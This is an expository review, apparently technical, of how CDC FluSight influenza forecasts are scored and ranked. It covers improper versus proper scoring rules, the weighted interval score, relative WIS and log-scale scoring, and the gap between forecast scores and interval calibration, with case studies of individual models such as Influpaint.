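Suppose a forecaster is sure that flu will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and considers the three weeks equally likely. An honest forecast gives each week a probability of 1/3. If the peak comes in week 4, the window covers all three weeks and the score is 0. If it comes in week 3 or 5, the window covers only two of them and the score is ln(2/3) = −0.41. The honest forecast's expected score is therefore −0.27.

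A forecaster who instead puts all the probability on week 4 scores 0 every time, because the peak is never more than a week away. This falsely certain forecast scores higher in two of the three cases and the same in the third.

The same thing happens with less extreme beliefs. Bracher shows that the multibin score of a forecast equals, up to a constant, the plain logarithmic score of a blurred copy. The copy spreads each bin's probability evenly over that bin and its d neighbours on each side. Since the plain score is proper, forecasters do best when the blurred copy matches their beliefs, so they have to submit a forecast sharper than those beliefs.

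The size of the distortion can be calculated from the variances. Spreading probability evenly over 11 bins, each a tenth of a point wide, adds 0.10 to the variance. A forecaster whose honest standard deviation is 0.5 points has a variance of 0.25, so they would aim to submit a forecast with a variance of about 0.15, which gives a standard deviation of 0.39 points, or 23% too small.

The submission with the best expected score can also favor a different week from the one the forecaster thinks is the most likely peak. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance of being the peak and week 3 a 20% chance, with the rest on weeks 4 to 6. To maximize the expected score, the forecaster would have to submit about 91% on week 3 and nothing on week 2. This is because probability on week 3 earns credit if the peak comes in week 2, 3 or 4, but probability on week 2 earns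 none if the peak comes in week 4.

Bracher then tried the trick on real forecasts. The Los Alamos National Laboratory had one of FluSight's strongest teams, and Bracher altered its national forecasts for 2016–17 to maximise their expected multibin score, taking the team's own probabilities as the truth. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets:

| Target | Average score as submitted | Average score after alteration |
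|---|---|---|
| ILI 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| ILI 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| ILI 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| ILI 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Onset week | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Peak intensity | −0.62 | −0.59 |

Altering the forecasts raises skill from 0.74 to 0.83 for ILI one week ahead, without adding any information about flu. The gain is smaller for the other targets, and these results come from one team in one season. The altered ILI forecasts were also useless to a health department because they consisted of spikes of probability separated by gaps.

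### The defence, and the return to the plain score

Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had used the multibin score to compare FluSight models over several seasons, replied to Bracher in the same journal with *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*. They had already acknowledged that the score was improper, but they defended it because it measured what they had called in their earlier comparison "accuracy of practical significance".

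The multibin score has the advantage of being easier for health officials to understand. A multibin skill of 0.7 means that a team typically gave a 70% probability to the range within about half a percentage point of the truth. Plain skill is harder to interpret because the bins are so narrow. If ILI is uncertain by a standard deviation of 0.3 points, even an ideal forecaster has a plain skill of only about 0.08.

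Bracher strongly doubts that teams exploited the flaw on purpose, but points out that modellers routinely tune their models to the score used to evaluate them, and could produce oversharp forecasts without noticing. Reich and colleagues returned to the matter later in 2019, in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza*. They accept that the score could tempt teams to modify their forecasts, but write that the FluSight Network, a group of teams that pooled their models, did not do this. Most of the network's models were tuned to the plain score, but its ensembles were tuned to the multibin score.

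Bracher worried about this kind of tuning, though it could do less harm here. Weights in an average of existing forecasts can favour the sharper models, but they can't produce spikes that none of the models has. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) had avoided the problem altogether in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, where they chose their ensemble weights using the plain score because it is proper.

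Bracher suggested judging forecasts by a proper score and publishing a more readable measure next to it. I doubt public health would lose anything by that.

For the 2019–20 season, the CDC went back to counting only the correct bin and kept the floor at −10, as *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply.

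### Why quantiles replaced bins

FluSight used the plain logarithmic score for one more season. When the challenge resumed in 2021–22 with hospital admissions as its target, it adopted the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's quantile format, and Mathis and colleagues evaluated the forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS).

Bins suit ILI because it is a percentage with a limited range. The same 131 bins, from 0 to 13% plus one for anything higher, worked for every region. Admissions have no such common scale. Bins ten admissions wide would be finer than necessary for the nation, which can have tens of thousands of admissions in a week, and too coarse for Vermont. But giving each state its own bins would make its scores depend on the widths chosen. Halving the width of every bin roughly halves the probability in each, which lowers the logarithmic score by about 0.69.

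Quantile forecasts don't require bins chosen in advance, and each team's numbers fall where it expects the outcome to be. Submissions are also smaller, since a full weekly file has 4,876 numbers as quantiles but would have about 28,000 with 131 bins per distribution.

The logarithmic score is calculated from the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, which can't be determined from 23 quantiles alone. For example, 5% of the probability lies between the 0.50 and 0.55 quantiles, but the quantiles don't show how it is distributed within that range. Similarly, the 1% above the 0.99 quantile could be distributed in any way over higher values. The CDC could have filled these gaps with assumptions, but the scores of the worst misses would then have depended mostly on those assumptions.

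The CDC did not need to find fault with the plain logarithmic score to give it up. Hines and colleagues still use it, in exponentiated form, for the ILI seasons in their 2026 review of ten seasons.

### Re-scoring the 2016–17 season

In their 2021 paper on the WIS, Bracher, Ray and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule changes which models look good. They scored 26 models' ILI forecasts from 2016–17, one to four weeks ahead, under six rules: the plain and multibin logarithmic scores, the CRPS, the WIS, the interval score of the 80% interval, and the absolute error of the median.

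The WIS matched the CRPS almost perfectly. It also agreed well with the multibin score, which makes sense because both give credit for near misses. It agreed less with the plain logarithmic score, partly because FluOutlook's two well-centred models with light tails scored very poorly under that rule but comparatively well under the others.

A calculation with normal distributions shows why. If the truth has a standard deviation of 1 and a forecaster states s, the expected logarithmic score falls short of the honest forecaster's by

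ln(s) + 1/(2s²) − ½

Forecasting with half the correct standard deviation (s = 0.5) lowers the expected logarithmic score by 0.81, which cuts skill by 55%, but it worsens the CRPS by only about 8%. Under the logarithmic score, this error is as harmful as placing the centre of the forecast 1.27 standard deviations too high or too low. Under the CRPS, the equivalent shift is 0.40 standard deviations.

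The WIS and the multibin score were both lenient towards the FluOutlook models, but they give forecasters different incentives. A team whose intervals are too narrow can still expect a better WIS if it widens them to match its beliefs, whereas a team whose intervals already match its beliefs can expect a better multibin score if it narrows them.

KCDE had a better average WIS than SARIMA in the same season, but its 80% intervals were probably too wide, since they contained every outcome. If misses were independent, calibrated 80% intervals would contain every outcome in a season of about 30 weekly forecasts only about once in 800 seasons. The true odds are less extreme because errors in neighbouring weeks are related, but KCDE could probably have beaten SARIMA by more with narrower intervals. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, which is well within the range of chance for calibrated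 intervals.

### When 190 patients arrive

Two proper scores can also disagree about a single outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues give an example with two negative binomial forecasts of a count, F and G. F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, while G has a mean of 80 and is slightly sharper, with a standard deviation of 27. The observed value is 190, far above the 98% interval of either forecast.

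| | F | G | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 80 | |
| Probability of exactly 190 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 16,000 | |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −9.4 | −9.7 | F |
| WIS (lower is better) | 105.3 | 88.9 | G |

(The WIS values are those in Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Correction*, which replaced slightly lower figures in the original paper.)

F has the better logarithmic score because its longer upper tail makes 190 about 38% more probable than it is under G, but G has the better WIS because most of its quantiles are closer to 190.

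The argument for the logarithmic score is that a forecaster should be judged only on the probability given to what happened, not on how much went to other values, such as 80 or 100. Brooks and colleagues also interpret the difference between two forecasters' average scores as the rate at which one would win money from the other if each bet according to their forecasts. Anyone who needs to know how likely an extreme week is has reason to prefer this score.

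The argument for the WIS is that a forecast should get some credit for being close. If the count is hospital patients, a hospital that prepared for G's mean would be 110 beds short, and one that prepared for F's would be 130 short. The WIS is also less sensitive to data revisions, because changing the observed count by one changes the score by at most one.

The two rules' results differ more for still higher outcomes. At 300, F's probability is about 34 times G's, while G's WIS is still better by 16.4. With the CDC's floor, however, both forecasts would get a logarithmic score of −10, so F would get no credit for its longer tail.

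## How are thousands of forecasts turned into one ranking?

In 2022–23 a model could make more than 6,000 forecasts, one for each combination of 52 places, 30 weeks and four horizons. Each forecast gets a weighted interval score (WIS). To rank the models, the CDC has to decide which scores count and how to average them when some teams skipped the difficult weeks.

### Which forecasts count

A model enters the ranking only if its team submitted at least 75% of the requested forecasts for the states, Washington D.C. and Puerto Rico. A team could therefore miss seven of the 30 weeks and still qualify. According to Mathis and colleagues, this rule excluded three models in 2021–22 and 12 in 2022–23. In 2025–26, 39 of the 53 models qualified. The CDC lists ten that did not, even though it had used their forecasts in the FluSight ensemble.

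The rule can exclude interesting models. In 2022–23 it excluded LUCompUncertLab-humanjudgment, the only model whose 95% intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes while admissions rose and peaked that autumn and winter.

Hospitals correct their figures after publication, so the CDC scores each season's forecasts against a single fixed version of the data. It used the version from 12 September 2022 for the first season and 13 June 2023 for the second. The second date was only three days after the last predicted week ended, leaving little time to correct the final weeks. Most corrections were small, with 94% of updates in 2021–22 and 83% in 2022–23 changing a place's weekly count by fewer than ten admissions.

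Before scoring, the CDC rounds quantiles below the median down, those above it up, and the median to the nearest whole number. Otherwise, a 50% interval from 2.1 to 2.9 admissions could never contain the outcome, because hospitals report admissions in whole numbers. Rounding changes that interval to 2 to 3. It widens each interval by less than two admissions, which makes little difference in Texas but can noticeably raise coverage in a state with few patients.

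The CDC leaves national forecasts out of the main average. If errors were proportional to counts, the single national forecast would weigh as much as the forecasts for all 52 places combined.

### The baseline and its intervals

The CDC then compares each model with the FluSight baseline, whose median forecast at every horizon is last week's count. The baseline's spread comes from all past week-to-week changes in the location being forecast, applied in both directions around the median, then smoothed and cut off at zero. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar baseline as a "neutral model", meant only as a reference point.

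The CDC baseline's intervals matter because every other model's WIS is compared with the baseline's. Suppose the baseline gave only last week's count, with no intervals, and outcomes were normally distributed around that count. A team could then get a relative WIS of 0.63 by adding calibrated intervals to the same count, without predicting any change in flu.

The real baseline's intervals are too narrow in the tails. Its 95% intervals covered 83% of outcomes in 2021–22 and 74% in 2022–23. Their width is based on past changes, so a place that has seen only mild seasons gets narrow intervals when a sharp one arrives. This may partly explain why twice as many models beat the baseline in the second season as in the first. It also makes a relative score of 0.8 in one season hard to compare with 0.8 in another.

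### Relative WIS

Dividing a model's average WIS by the baseline's would be enough if every team forecast everything. To deal with gaps, the CDC uses a tournament of pairs, which Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describe along with the software that runs it. For each pair of models i and j, the software takes only the forecasts that both made and calculates

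θ(i, j) = average WIS of i / average WIS of j

It then takes the geometric mean of a model's ratios against all M models, counting the ratio with itself as 1, and divides by the same figure for the baseline:

θ(i) = [θ(i, 1) × θ(i, 2) × … × θ(i, M)]^(1/M)

relative WIS of i = θ(i) / θ(baseline)

In a hypothetical season with 15 quiet weeks and five hard ones, three models submit forecasts. The baseline and a model called Steady forecast every week. The third model, called Absent, skips the hard weeks and so submits only 75% of the forecasts.

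| | Baseline | Steady | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average WIS in quiet weeks | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Average WIS in hard weeks | 200 | 140 | – |
| Plain average over forecasts made | 65 | 47 | 24 |
| Relative WIS | 1 | 0.75 | 1.16 |

By the plain average, Absent wins easily, although on average it did worse than both rivals in the weeks when it took part. The pairwise ratios correct this:

- Absent has ratios of 24/20 = 1.2 against the baseline and 24/16 = 1.5 against Steady. With the 1 for itself, the geometric mean is 1.216.
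- Steady has 47/65 = 0.72 against the baseline over all 20 weeks and 16/24 = 0.67 against Absent over the quiet ones, for a mean of 0.784.
- The baseline has 65/47 = 1.38 against Steady and 20/24 = 0.83 against Absent, for a mean of 1.048.

Dividing the first two means by 1.048 gives 1.16 and 0.75.

Steady's direct ratio to the baseline was 0.72, and that would have been its relative WIS if Absent had not entered. A model's relative WIS therefore depends slightly on which other models took part. The method also cannot show how Absent would have done in the hard weeks. In effect, it treats a model's record against other models in the weeks it forecast as a fair guide to the weeks it missed.

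In 2022–23, the correction reversed how some models compared with the baseline. UNC_IDD-InfluPaint, which submitted 76% of the forecasts, had a plain average WIS of 61.1, better than the baseline's 67.7, but a relative WIS of 1.05. VTSanghani-ExogModel, which submitted 80%, had a plain average of 72.3, worse than the baseline's, but a relative WIS of 0.98.

Average errors can mislead when teams skip different places, just as they can when teams skip different weeks. Cramer and colleagues left US territories out of their plain averages because models often correctly predicted few or no deaths there, so including them would have lowered a team's average error.

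### Why large states and peak weeks dominate

Comparing each pair of models on the forecasts they share doesn't change how much each forecast counts. The WIS is measured in admissions, so forecasts count more where admissions are higher, because errors there are larger.

Suppose the expected number of admissions is 2,000 in a large state and 50 in a small one, with a standard deviation of 20% of the expected count in each. The ideal forecaster's expected WIS is about 201 in the large state and 5 in the small one. Reducing the large state's score by 2.5% would therefore lower the average as much as predicting the small state's count exactly every week. Weeks with more admissions also count more. National admissions fell from 26,600 in the peak week of December 2022 to about 3,000 a week by the end of January, so the same percentage error counted almost nine times as much at the peak.

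This can affect a ranking. For example, InfluPaint beat the baseline in about 80% of places in 2022–23, but its overall relative WIS was still above 1, presumably because it did worse than the baseline where the counts were large.

### Scoring the logarithms

An alternative is to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before calculating the WIS. Mathis and colleagues did this to check their main results, and the CDC made it the main method for 2023–24, as its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* explains. Hines and colleagues use it for all the hospital seasons in their review.

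The case for it comes from Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. On the log scale, predicting 2,000 admissions when 1,000 arrive costs the same as predicting 200 when 100 arrive, so the score measures relative error. It also measures how well a forecaster judged the epidemic's growth. If admissions start at y₀ and grow at an average rate r for t weeks, they reach y₀ × exp(r × t), and a forecaster who expected a rate r̂ has an error of

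|ln ŷ − ln y| = t × |r̂ − r|

Suppose a state has 100 admissions and a true growth rate of 0.3 a week, which takes it to 246 after three weeks. A forecaster who expected 0.1 predicts 135 and misses by 111. One who expected 0.5 predicts 448 and misses by 202. Both misjudged the growth rate by 0.2 and have an error of 0.6 on the log scale, but on the natural scale the error of the one who guessed too high is almost twice as large.

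Taking logarithms also gives places more equal weight. In forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, Bosse and colleagues found that when the predicted count was ten times as high, the WIS was roughly seven times as high. After they took logarithms, scores hardly depended on the count, though they were slightly higher where it was small. The log scale also reduced the penalty for missing the end of a wave and increased the penalty for missing the start.

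Taking logarithms keeps the score proper and doesn't change coverage. A forecaster should submit the same quantiles whether the counts or their logarithms are scored, because if there is a 75% chance of fewer than 120 admissions, there is also a 75% chance that the logarithm will be below ln(120).

The logarithmic scale works least well for small counts. Zero has no logarithm, so Mathis and colleagues add 1 to every count before taking logarithms. Predicting no admissions when two patients are admitted then gives an error of ln(3), the same as predicting 1,000 when about 3,000 are admitted. An interval from 0 to 20 is as wide on this scale as one from 1,000 to about 21,000. Adding a larger constant would reduce this effect, but it would also make the score behave more like absolute error.

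Bracher and colleagues defended the natural scale because it gives more weight to high counts, which matter most for public health. A shortage of 2,000 hospital beds is a bigger problem than a shortage of two. But health officials may care just as much about spotting a rise while numbers are still low, and scores that depend mostly on a few large states in a few weeks provide little evidence of who forecasts well. The log scale seems better for judging how well teams state their uncertainty, as long as tiny counts don't dominate the scores, though the natural scale is better for estimating how many beds a hospital system would be off by if it relied on the forecasts.

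For 2021–22, Mathis and colleagues report that the change of scale left the ranking as it was. Their published scores do show some movement in the middle: GT-FluFNP went from 1.03 to 0.98 and CU-ensemble from 1.08 to 0.98, which took both from just behind the baseline to just ahead of it. In 2022–23 the same five models stayed on top, with small changes of order among them. Lower down, the scale decided whether five models beat the baseline:

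| Model, 2022–23 | Relative WIS, natural scale | Relative WIS, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| CEPH-Rtrend_fluH | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| UGA_flucast-OKeeffe | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| VTSanghani-ExogModel | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| UNC_IDD-InfluPaint | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.88 | 0.82 |

The Johns Hopkins model, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, rose from last place to sixth. Its 95% intervals covered 80% of outcomes, more than the baseline's did, so its poor score on the natural scale is probably due to a few very large misses at high counts.

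Taking logarithms of the scores after scoring, instead of the counts before scoring, makes the result improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, a forecaster then got the best expected result by understating the standard deviation by 10%. The CDC writes that for 2023–24 it compared each model's "geometric mean WIS" with the baseline's. This problem doesn't arise if that means the geometric mean of the pairwise ratios, as in earlier seasons. But a geometric mean of the scores of individual forecasts would rank models by the average logarithm of their scores, which would slightly favour intervals that are too narrow.

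### Ranks and pooled coverage

Mathis and colleagues also rank the models separately for each place, week and horizon. If n models made the forecast and one of them came r-th, its standardised rank is

1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1)

For each forecast, the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The third best of 16 gets 0.87, whether the forecast was for California at the peak of the flu season or for Vermont in May. If all models were equally good, each model's ranks would be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

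Some models' ranks instead bunch at both ends. Cramer and colleagues saw this in COVID-19 models that were often overconfident. The models' narrow intervals scored very well when the outcome fell close to the prediction and very badly when it didn't. Seven FluSight models had two-peaked ranks in 2021–22 and five in 2022–23.

Ranks are a poor basis for choosing a model because they ignore how much better one forecast is than another. By rank, one good week cancels one disastrous week, but in the earlier example with two forecasts, the sharper one needed at least nine good weeks to offset one disastrous week when scored by WIS.

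Coverage also ignores size. Mathis and colleagues pool it over all places and weeks, counting each forecast once, as a hit or a miss. If a model's 95% intervals cover 95% of outcomes in the 40 smaller places but only 60% in the 12 largest, its pooled coverage is 87%. The extra misses make its average WIS on the natural scale much worse, because they occur where admissions are highest. If the low coverage were in the 12 smallest places instead, pooled coverage would still be 87%, but the extra misses would barely affect the average WIS.

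## Do the best-scoring models also have the best-calibrated intervals?

The best-scoring models do not reliably have the best-calibrated intervals. In 2022–23, the 95% intervals of the model with the best relative WIS contained only 78% of outcomes. The season before, a model whose 95% intervals contained 91% of outcomes scored 39% worse than the baseline. Across all models, those with better scores tend to have better coverage, but the ranking is much more closely related to the accuracy of the median forecast.

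### Centre, width and coverage in two seasons

The table shows a few instructive cases from the results Mathis and colleagues published for the first two hospital seasons. The median's error is the average distance, in admissions, between a model's median forecast and the outcome.

| Model | Relative WIS | Median's error | 50% coverage | 95% coverage | WIS ÷ median's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
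| **2021–22** | | | | | |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 | 18.9 | 47% | 90% | 0.66 |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.82 | 20.8 | 48% | 86% | 0.67 |
| UMass-trends_ensemble | 0.85 | 22.2 | 71% | 97% | 0.65 |
| SGroup-RandomForest | 0.91 | 23.9 | 47% | 95% | 0.65 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 1.02 | 22.3 | 32% | 63% | 0.77 |
| UT_FluCast-Voltaire | 1.39 | 35.2 | 50% | 91% | 0.67 |
| GH-Flusight | 1.81 | 31.9 | 6% | 13% | 0.97 |
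| **2022–23** | | | | | |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 0.61 | 58.0 | 42% | 78% | 0.73 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.67 | 65.9 | 49% | 87% | 0.67 |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.77 | 71.0 | 56% | 81% | 0.73 |
| UMass-trends_ensemble | 0.80 | 79.4 | 63% | 89% | 0.68 |

The last column is a model's average WIS divided by the error of its median. A team that enters one number for all 23 quantiles gets exactly 1. A calibrated forecaster with normally distributed errors gets about 0.63, or somewhat more if the errors have heavy tails. The ratio is therefore a rough guide to how much the intervals improved the score over the median alone.

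Voltaire, a statistical model from the University of Texas, had almost the same coverage and ratio in 2021–22 as CMU-TimeSeries, the season's winner from Carnegie Mellon University. But its medians were off by 86% more on average, and its relative WIS was 88% higher. Its intervals must have been roughly twice as wide to cover as many outcomes with such inaccurate medians.

The mismatch between calibration and score is milder for SGroup-RandomForest. Its 95% intervals covered 95% of outcomes, a rate no other model achieved in either season, but it came fifth in 2021–22 because four models had more accurate medians.

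MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, which simulates how flu spreads through the population, won in 2022–23 because its medians were accurate, despite its narrow intervals. Its medians were 12% closer to the truth than those of CMU-TimeSeries, but its WIS was only 5% better because the narrow intervals erased more than half of its lead. If its ratio of WIS to median error had matched CMU-TimeSeries's, its relative WIS would have been about 0.57 instead of 0.61.

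Three models from 2021–22 come close to a controlled comparison of widths, because their medians were equally accurate, with errors between 22.19 and 22.25 admissions:

| Model, 2021–22 | 50% coverage | 95% coverage | Average WIS | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass-trends_ensemble | 71% | 97% | 14.4 | 0.85 |
| CEID-Walk | 52% | 82% | 15.6 | 0.93 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 32% | 63% | 17.2 | 1.02 |

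The model with the widest intervals did best, even though its 50% intervals covered far too much. The one with the narrowest intervals had a WIS 20% higher and fell behind the baseline. That is a bigger loss than normal distributions would lead one to expect: with normal errors, halving the width of every interval raises the expected WIS by only about 10%. Real errors in flu forecasts have heavier tails, and the worst misses probably came where admissions were high. (The comparison isn't perfect, since CEID-Walk and MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH each skipped about a tenth of the forecasts.)

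MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH also shows that an overconfident model can rank well in many individual weeks. In 2021–22, 39% of its forecasts ranked in the top quarter for their place, week and horizon, the same share as PSI-DICE, which came third. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH lost its advantage in the weeks when its intervals missed the observed value.

GH-Flusight's intervals were so narrow that it scored almost the same as if it had submitted only its medians (a ratio of 0.97). Wider intervals alone would not have given it a good score, because even with a ratio of 0.67, its relative WIS would have been about 1.25.

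### How closely do scores and coverage agree?

A rank correlation puts a number on the overall pattern. It is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders have nothing to do with each other. One list here is the models' relative WIS. The other is their coverage error, meaning the distance between 95% and the share of outcomes that their 95% intervals contained. From the published figures, the correlations are:

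| Rank correlation of relative WIS with | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% coverage error, all models | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 95% coverage error, six best-scoring models | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Median's error, all models | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The counts include the baseline and the ensemble, which makes 23 models in 2021–22 and 18 in 2022–23.

The correlation of about 0.6 is moderate, and comes mostly from the bottom of the table, where models such as GH-Flusight and SigSci-CREG had both bad scores and very low coverage. Among the six best models, coverage didn't indicate which scored better. In 2022–23, the top-scoring model had the worst coverage of the six, and the sixth-ranked model had the best. Six models are too few to conclude that good coverage hurts a leading model's score, and nothing in how the score is calculated would cause that.

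The correlation of 0.6 also doesn't mean that better calibration caused the better scores. Badly placed medians worsen both the WIS and coverage, because intervals of a given width miss more often when they are poorly centred. The much higher correlation with the median's error is also partly built in, since all 23 quantiles tend to move with the median. The models aren't independent of each other either, as five of the 23 models in 2021–22 came from a single team at Lehigh University.

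Almost every model was overconfident. Only four of the 23 models had 95% intervals that covered at least 90% of outcomes in 2021–22, and none of the 18 did in 2022–23. Mathis and colleagues suggest that the shortage of comparable past data may have contributed, and they name UMass-trends_ensemble as the one exception. The undercoverage was mostly in the tails. In 2022–23, eight models had 50% coverage within five percentage points of the target, including CU-ensemble, whose 50% intervals covered 51% of outcomes and whose 95% intervals covered 70%. Widening all of CU-ensemble's intervals by the factor needed to correct the 95% intervals would have made its 50% intervals too wide.

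Comparing the two seasons gives another reason not to infer calibration from a relative score. The ensemble and ten team models qualified in both seasons, and the relative WIS of all 11 improved from the first to the second. But 95% coverage fell for seven of them, including CMU-TimeSeries, PSI-DICE and the ensemble. The baseline's coverage also fell, so a model could become more overconfident and still improve its score relative to the baseline.

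### The seasons since

Coverage was better in 2023–24, a season of moderate severity. Nine models, including the ensemble, had 95% intervals that contained more than 90% of outcomes. The CDC wrote that models with high coverage were "often, but not always" those with the lowest relative WIS, which is roughly consistent with a correlation of 0.6. The ensemble beat 27 of the 28 eligible models on the log scale, and only UMass-flusion, which combines several sources of flu data, did better. The baseline beat nine models.

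The 2024–25 season was harder. Redman and Mullany (2026), in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, describe a late season with two peaks several weeks apart and more than 50,000 admissions in the worst week, compared with fewer than 25,000 the winter before. Even so, the ensemble's coverage held up. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, scored it over part of each of three seasons, with these results for the states and territories:

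| Season | Weeks scored | Ensemble's WIS | WIS compared with baseline | 50% coverage | 95% coverage | Baseline's 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 14 | 62 | 0.73 | 46% | 81% | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 23 | 43 | 0.74 | 51% | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 21 | 75 | 0.60 | 61% | 91% | 78% |

The ensemble's 2024–25 season looks different on each of the three measures. Its average WIS was the worst of the three seasons because admissions were much higher, which made the absolute errors larger. Its WIS relative to the baseline was the best of the three, because the baseline carries forward last week's count, which works badly when counts change fast. Its 95% coverage was much like the season before, but its 50% intervals had become too wide. Neither version of the WIS shows whether the ensemble's stated uncertainty could be trusted, so readers need the coverage columns to judge that.

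Most individual models did worse on coverage. Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group behind CMU-TimeSeries, reviewed the 2024–25 season and found that most models' extreme quantiles were too close together. Only about a quarter of the models had 50% intervals that covered between 40% and 60% of outcomes. CEPH-Rtrend_fluH had the most accurate medians that season, with an error of 187 admissions against the ensemble's 197, but PSI-PROF had the best average WIS, 129 against the ensemble's 141.

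Delphi also ran a real version of the long-run forecaster, which has calibrated intervals but no current information. Its climate_geo_agged model pools admission rates from all places at the same time of year in past seasons and uses the quantiles of that pool as its forecast. In effect, it makes one prediction for the whole country and scales it to each state's population. Its 90% intervals covered 90% of outcomes in 2024–25, but Delphi calls it "otherwise quite inaccurate", and it scored clearly worse than most other models.

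The same history is more useful in the tails than in the centre. Another Delphi model, climate_linear, combines the climate forecast with a straight-line extrapolation of the last four weeks. It relies mainly on the extrapolation for the median, and on the climate forecast for the tails at longer horizons. The weight on the climate forecast is the product of two numbers. One rises with the horizon, from 5% for the week just past to 90% for the furthest week. The other rises from 10% at the median to 100% at the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles. The climate forecast therefore has a weight of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% in the median for the week just past, and 0.90 × 1 = 90% in the outermost quantiles for the furthest week.

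A model's season-wide score can also depend heavily on a few forecasts. In 2024–25, Redman and Mullany entered a model called JHUAPL-DMD, which splits recent data into growing, shrinking and oscillating components and projects them forward. It beat both the baseline and CMU-TimeSeries in the first five weeks, when admissions kept growing, and did about as well as CMU-TimeSeries at the end of the season. Around the peak, it kept projecting growth and its forecasts were far too high. Its average state WIS for the season was 191, compared with 163 for the baseline and 109 for CMU-TimeSeries.

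When they later capped every forecast at the highest count its location had seen in the previous two seasons, the average fell to 142, better than the baseline, which shows how much of the bad average came from extreme overshoots. They point out that such a cap is not a general remedy, because this season went well beyond the earlier ones.

In 2025–26, when weekly hospital admissions peaked at more than 40,000, the ensemble ranked 7th of 39 models. That was its lowest rank in the hospital-admission seasons for which the CDC has published a comparable overall ranking. The other models had improved, at least relative to the baseline. In 2022–23 the ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every location, and no team's model matched that. In 2025–26, according to the CDC, 12 models including the ensemble beat the baseline in every location.

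*Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) announced that a Google AI model had taken first place. The CDC ranks models mainly by relative WIS, so first place is good evidence of accurate forecasts overall but weak evidence about coverage. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, for example, won with 78% coverage.

### Influpaint's three seasons

Score and coverage diverge most for Influpaint, a University of North Carolina model that FluSight lists as UNC_IDD-InfluPaint. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) describes the model, which uses the method behind AI image generators. Influpaint treats a flu season as a picture with weeks along one axis and places along the other, where the brightness of each pixel represents the number of admissions. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures of plausible seasons.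 To forecast, Influpaint keeps the pixels for the weeks already observed and fills in the rest. It repeats this with new noise, 512 times in the published tests, and takes the forecast's quantiles from the resulting set of possible futures.

So the width of the intervals depends on how much the generated futures differ, which depends on the model's training data. Lemaitre and Lessler had only 20 real samples, so they added 1,240 simulated seasons from other flu models. A mix of 30% real and 70% simulated data worked best. Training on the real samples alone made the WIS about 9% worse, and training on the simulations alone made it about 12% worse.

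These are Influpaint's results in the live challenge:

| Season | Relative WIS | Average WIS | 50% coverage | Coverage of wider intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 1.05 | 61.1 | 40% | 75% (95% intervals) |
| 2023–24 | 1.10 | 61.9 | 29% | 72% (90% intervals) |
| 2024–25 | 0.71 | 97.9 | 15% | 53% (90% intervals) |

(The 2022–23 figures are from Mathis and colleagues. Lemaitre and Lessler give 36% for that season's 50% coverage.)

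In the early version, the observed weeks didn't line up with the generated ones where they met, which damaged the model's calibration. Its developers then refined the training data and the filling-in method. In 2023–24 it still ranked near the bottom, 24th of 27 on average WIS. In 2024–25 it had the best average WIS and the best median error of 36 models, but its coverage was the worst of its three seasons. If its errors were roughly normal, its 50% intervals were a little over a quarter as wide as they should have been, and its 90% intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been.

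Influpaint came first despite its narrow intervals mainly because its medians were very accurate, with an average error of only 128 admissions. The narrow intervals still worsened its score. Its WIS was 0.76 times its median's error, and if that ratio had been 0.67, as CMU-TimeSeries achieved in 2022–23, its average WIS would have been about 12% lower.

Influpaint's first place is also less impressive than it looks, because it came 11th on relative WIS, which corrects for skipped forecasts. It probably did better on the plain average because it had skipped some forecasts that were hard for everyone. Plain averages depend heavily on which forecasts are included. For the same season, CMU-TimeSeries has an average WIS of 140 in Delphi's review but 109 for the states in Redman and Mullany's paper. Influpaint's rank for 2022–23 also varied. Lemaitre and Lessler put it 10th of 17 on relative WIS,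 which fits the log-scale scores in the CDC's evaluation, but it was 14th on the natural scale.

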